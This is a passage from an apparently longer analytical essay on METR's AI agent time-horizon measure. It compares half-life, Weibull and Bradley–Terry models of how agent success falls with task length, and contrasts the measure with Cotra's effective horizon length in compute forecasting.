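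METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. None of the tasks includes a conversation with a manager, so METR (2026) says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project.

### Time and choices come apart

Human time includes reading, typing, waiting and checking as well as deciding. The table gives rough times for some tasks from earlier sections and a few variations. The choice counts assume the person already has the instructions.

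| Task | Human time | Consequential choices |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks and a known strategy, one move a second | 291 hours | 0 |
| Keeping a running total of 2,176 numbers, five seconds each | 3 hours | 0 |
| The invoice repair, if the tests take two hours to run | 2.5 hours | about 3 |
| The invoice repair | 30 minutes | about 3 |
| Sorting 40 customer messages into six queues | 5 minutes | up to 40 |

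The tasks without choices still give an agent many chances to fail, so human time may be a better measure of those chances than of the number of decisions. The message sorter makes up to 40 judgments in five minutes, and any of them could send a customer to the wrong team.

Even if every hour of human work involved the same number of choices, we could not work out that number from an agent's horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes might face seven choices per task and get each one right 90% of the time, or it might face hundreds and almost never get one wrong. If a new model makes half as many errors per choice, its horizon roughly doubles, even though the tasks contain the same choices.

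A direct test would count the turns or tokens that agents use on tasks with known human times. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis uses only each task's human time and each run's outcome, not how long the AI took. Turn counts would also depend on the agent, while the human time for a bug would not. Mittal takes 30 steps as typical for SWE-bench, but agents in one set-up that Zhang describes averaged about 64 turns on it. Even a good match between human time and turns would not show how many of the turns were consequential.

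### A half-life for agents

Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence in how success falls with length. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest pattern in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is the formula pⁿ with human minutes in place of turns, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ works like a radioactive half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This is close to the view that longer tasks involve more choices, although a subtask can also fail because of a slip rather than a wrong decision.

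The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The 80% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds four times in five, should be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.322$$

times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and he considered this close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09.

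Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. METR explains that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole logistic curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative fits lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54, close to the 60 that the half-life model would predict. Both probably don't apply in full, but the original 80% horizon of 27 minutes is clearly not a direct measurement. METR's revisions also changed the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 from March 2026, which raises the ratio from 0.25, below Ord's prediction, to 0.36, above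 it.

Another possibility is that the failure rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where s sets the scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with recent ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. But a κ of 0.6 still predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, well above 27. Ord had expected its κ to be closer to the human value, and said he was puzzled that it wasn't.

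People's results also departed from a constant failure rate in the original data. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies 0.4% success at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the curve mixed people of different abilities. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* adds that people in METR's tests tended to give up after a while, so their curve partly reflects how long they were willing to keep trying.

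### Length as a difficulty score

On another reading, a task's duration measures its difficulty and has nothing to do with the number of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares duration to a chess rating. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings determines their odds of winning. METR's equation has the same form if the agent's rating is α and the task's is β log₂ t. A task that takes people longer then has a higher rating, but the agent does not have to complete more steps to succeed. For example, a proof could take a mathematician a week because it depends on one idea that is hard to find.

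The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% success rate at its horizon. It uses κ = 0.6 for the Weibull curve and β = 0.6 for METR's curve, although the two numbers measure different things.

| Human time, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 35% |
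| 4 | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

The Weibull curve and METR's are almost the same near the horizon, where most of the data are. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven of the 14 models better than the other did. The two curves imply different mechanisms, so a good fit is weak evidence that long tasks consist of more steps. They also differ sharply in the reliability they predict. Ord notes that the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's.

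Nguyen and Fithian's results give the rating view some support. They estimated each model's general ability from all its results, allowing tasks to be harder or easier than their human time would suggest. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability to do software tasks, with human time as a convenient label for the scale.

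### Tasks of equal length

Tasks that take people the same time can be very different for an agent, and this alone could produce the gap between 27 and 93 minutes. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within every task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on a quarter of the tasks at every length and eight hours on the rest. It would succeed on 79% of tasks that take 27 minutes and 49% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, very close to the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. On one-hour tasks, it would succeed 6% of the time on the first kind and 92% on the second. Human time would then be a poor guide to the number of choices, the difficulty of each choice, or both.

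Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows more generally that when the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve, and so can tasks in which the failure rate rises. Hamilton's finding that κ is below 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task.

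Running the same task more than once provides better evidence. If a model had an even chance on a task and its runs were independent, six runs would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Many tasks in METR's data are much easier or harder than that for a given model, so independent runs would be unanimous about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets were unanimous. For the most part, then, a model either can do a particular task or can't, and human working time doesn't fully predict which. The invoice agent, for example, would fail on nearly every run because it nearly always blames the display code. But some of the agreement may come from shared infrastructure or nearly deterministic runs rather than from the tasks.

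Zhao uses the agreement between runs to test how the risk of failure grows with task length. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example of the two kinds of task, two runs at 4 hours 49 minutes both succeed 33% of the time, and a single run at 9 hours 38 minutes also succeeds 33% of the time. If the success rate of single runs in real data falls to that of paired runs at less than twice the length, the risk of failure grows faster than human time.

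The match did come early for the strongest models, after a median of 0.52 doublings of length on METR's newer set of tasks and 0.39 on the older one. A constant rate would give 1. Taken at face value, the lower figure means that doubling a task's length multiplies its accumulated risk by about six. For all five of the strongest models in the older data, the confidence interval lay entirely below 1 even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, this held for three of the five models that allowed the comparison.

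The result is fragile, though. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data had an interval entirely below 1. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that repeated runs are independent apart from the difficulty of the task. If these assumptions hold, the result could mean that the failure rate rises during a run, as it did when Sinha and colleagues' models read their own earlier errors, or that long tasks are harder per hour than short ones, for example because their parts depend on each other. As a test, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

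### Where human time predicts little

Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily below and above this range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If human time tracked the number of choices, a 30-minute task would have many more than a 2-minute one, and agents should have found it harder. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method, especially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

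Human time still predicts success well across the whole range of METR's software tasks, but it may not do so for other kinds of work. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that human time was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When METR extended its method to other benchmarks, it excluded any in which more than half of the models had a slope β below 0.25, because doubling human time then multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The published horizons for other domains therefore leave out the benchmarks where human time predicted worst. Turn counts also carry over poorly between kinds of work, as Wang, Bai and colleagues found with robots and web agents.

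### Cotra's horizon length

Ajeya Cotra used the word "horizon" in a third sense five years before METR's paper. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her formula was

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where F is the computation for one second of the model's experience at human speed, P is the number of the model's parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with P. H is what she called the *effective horizon length*. It is the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

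H depends on how soon feedback arrives and how noisy it is. In one of Cotra's examples, a model learns to master new video games as quickly as people do. She assumed it would take an hour of play to tell whether a change to the model had helped, and estimated that training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If one minute of play were enough, training would take a sixtieth as many. Cotra was more uncertain about H than about anything else in her estimate. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative AI, and her median estimate of the total computation ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on H.

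METR's horizon describes a finished model and gets longer as models improve, while Cotra's describes a training problem, and training is cheaper when it is shorter. Hers also differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, which is counted in actions and depends on a particular exploration policy. A customer-service call might count as a five-minute task by METR's measure. Cotra thought its H would be much shorter, because a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said, and a model can learn to write grammatical English from feedback on single tokens.

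She also described a long task with almost no choices in it. A simulated body with many joints has to learn to walk, and it gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is complicated, but the feedback comes quickly. The choice between left and right has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but it is so simple that very little of the network has to learn it. Cotra suggested averaging the two horizons by the amount of learning each requires. If walking takes 9,999 parts of the learning and direction takes one,

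$$H = \frac{9{,}999 \times 1 + 1 \times 10{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 2 \text{ steps}.$$

She didn't know how well this toy example represents real training, but pointed to OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2. By her figures, a game takes about 20 minutes, yet the agent learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast tactics made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

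Cotra expected imitation to shorten H similarly, since a model that copies recordings of experts gets immediate feedback, even if the work it copies took years to produce results. Pretraining on text works like this for the many steps that people have written down. But she thought a transformative AI might also have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. If that ability has to be trained by rewarding the results, as evolution did over generations, H could be months or years, however few choices each task contains.
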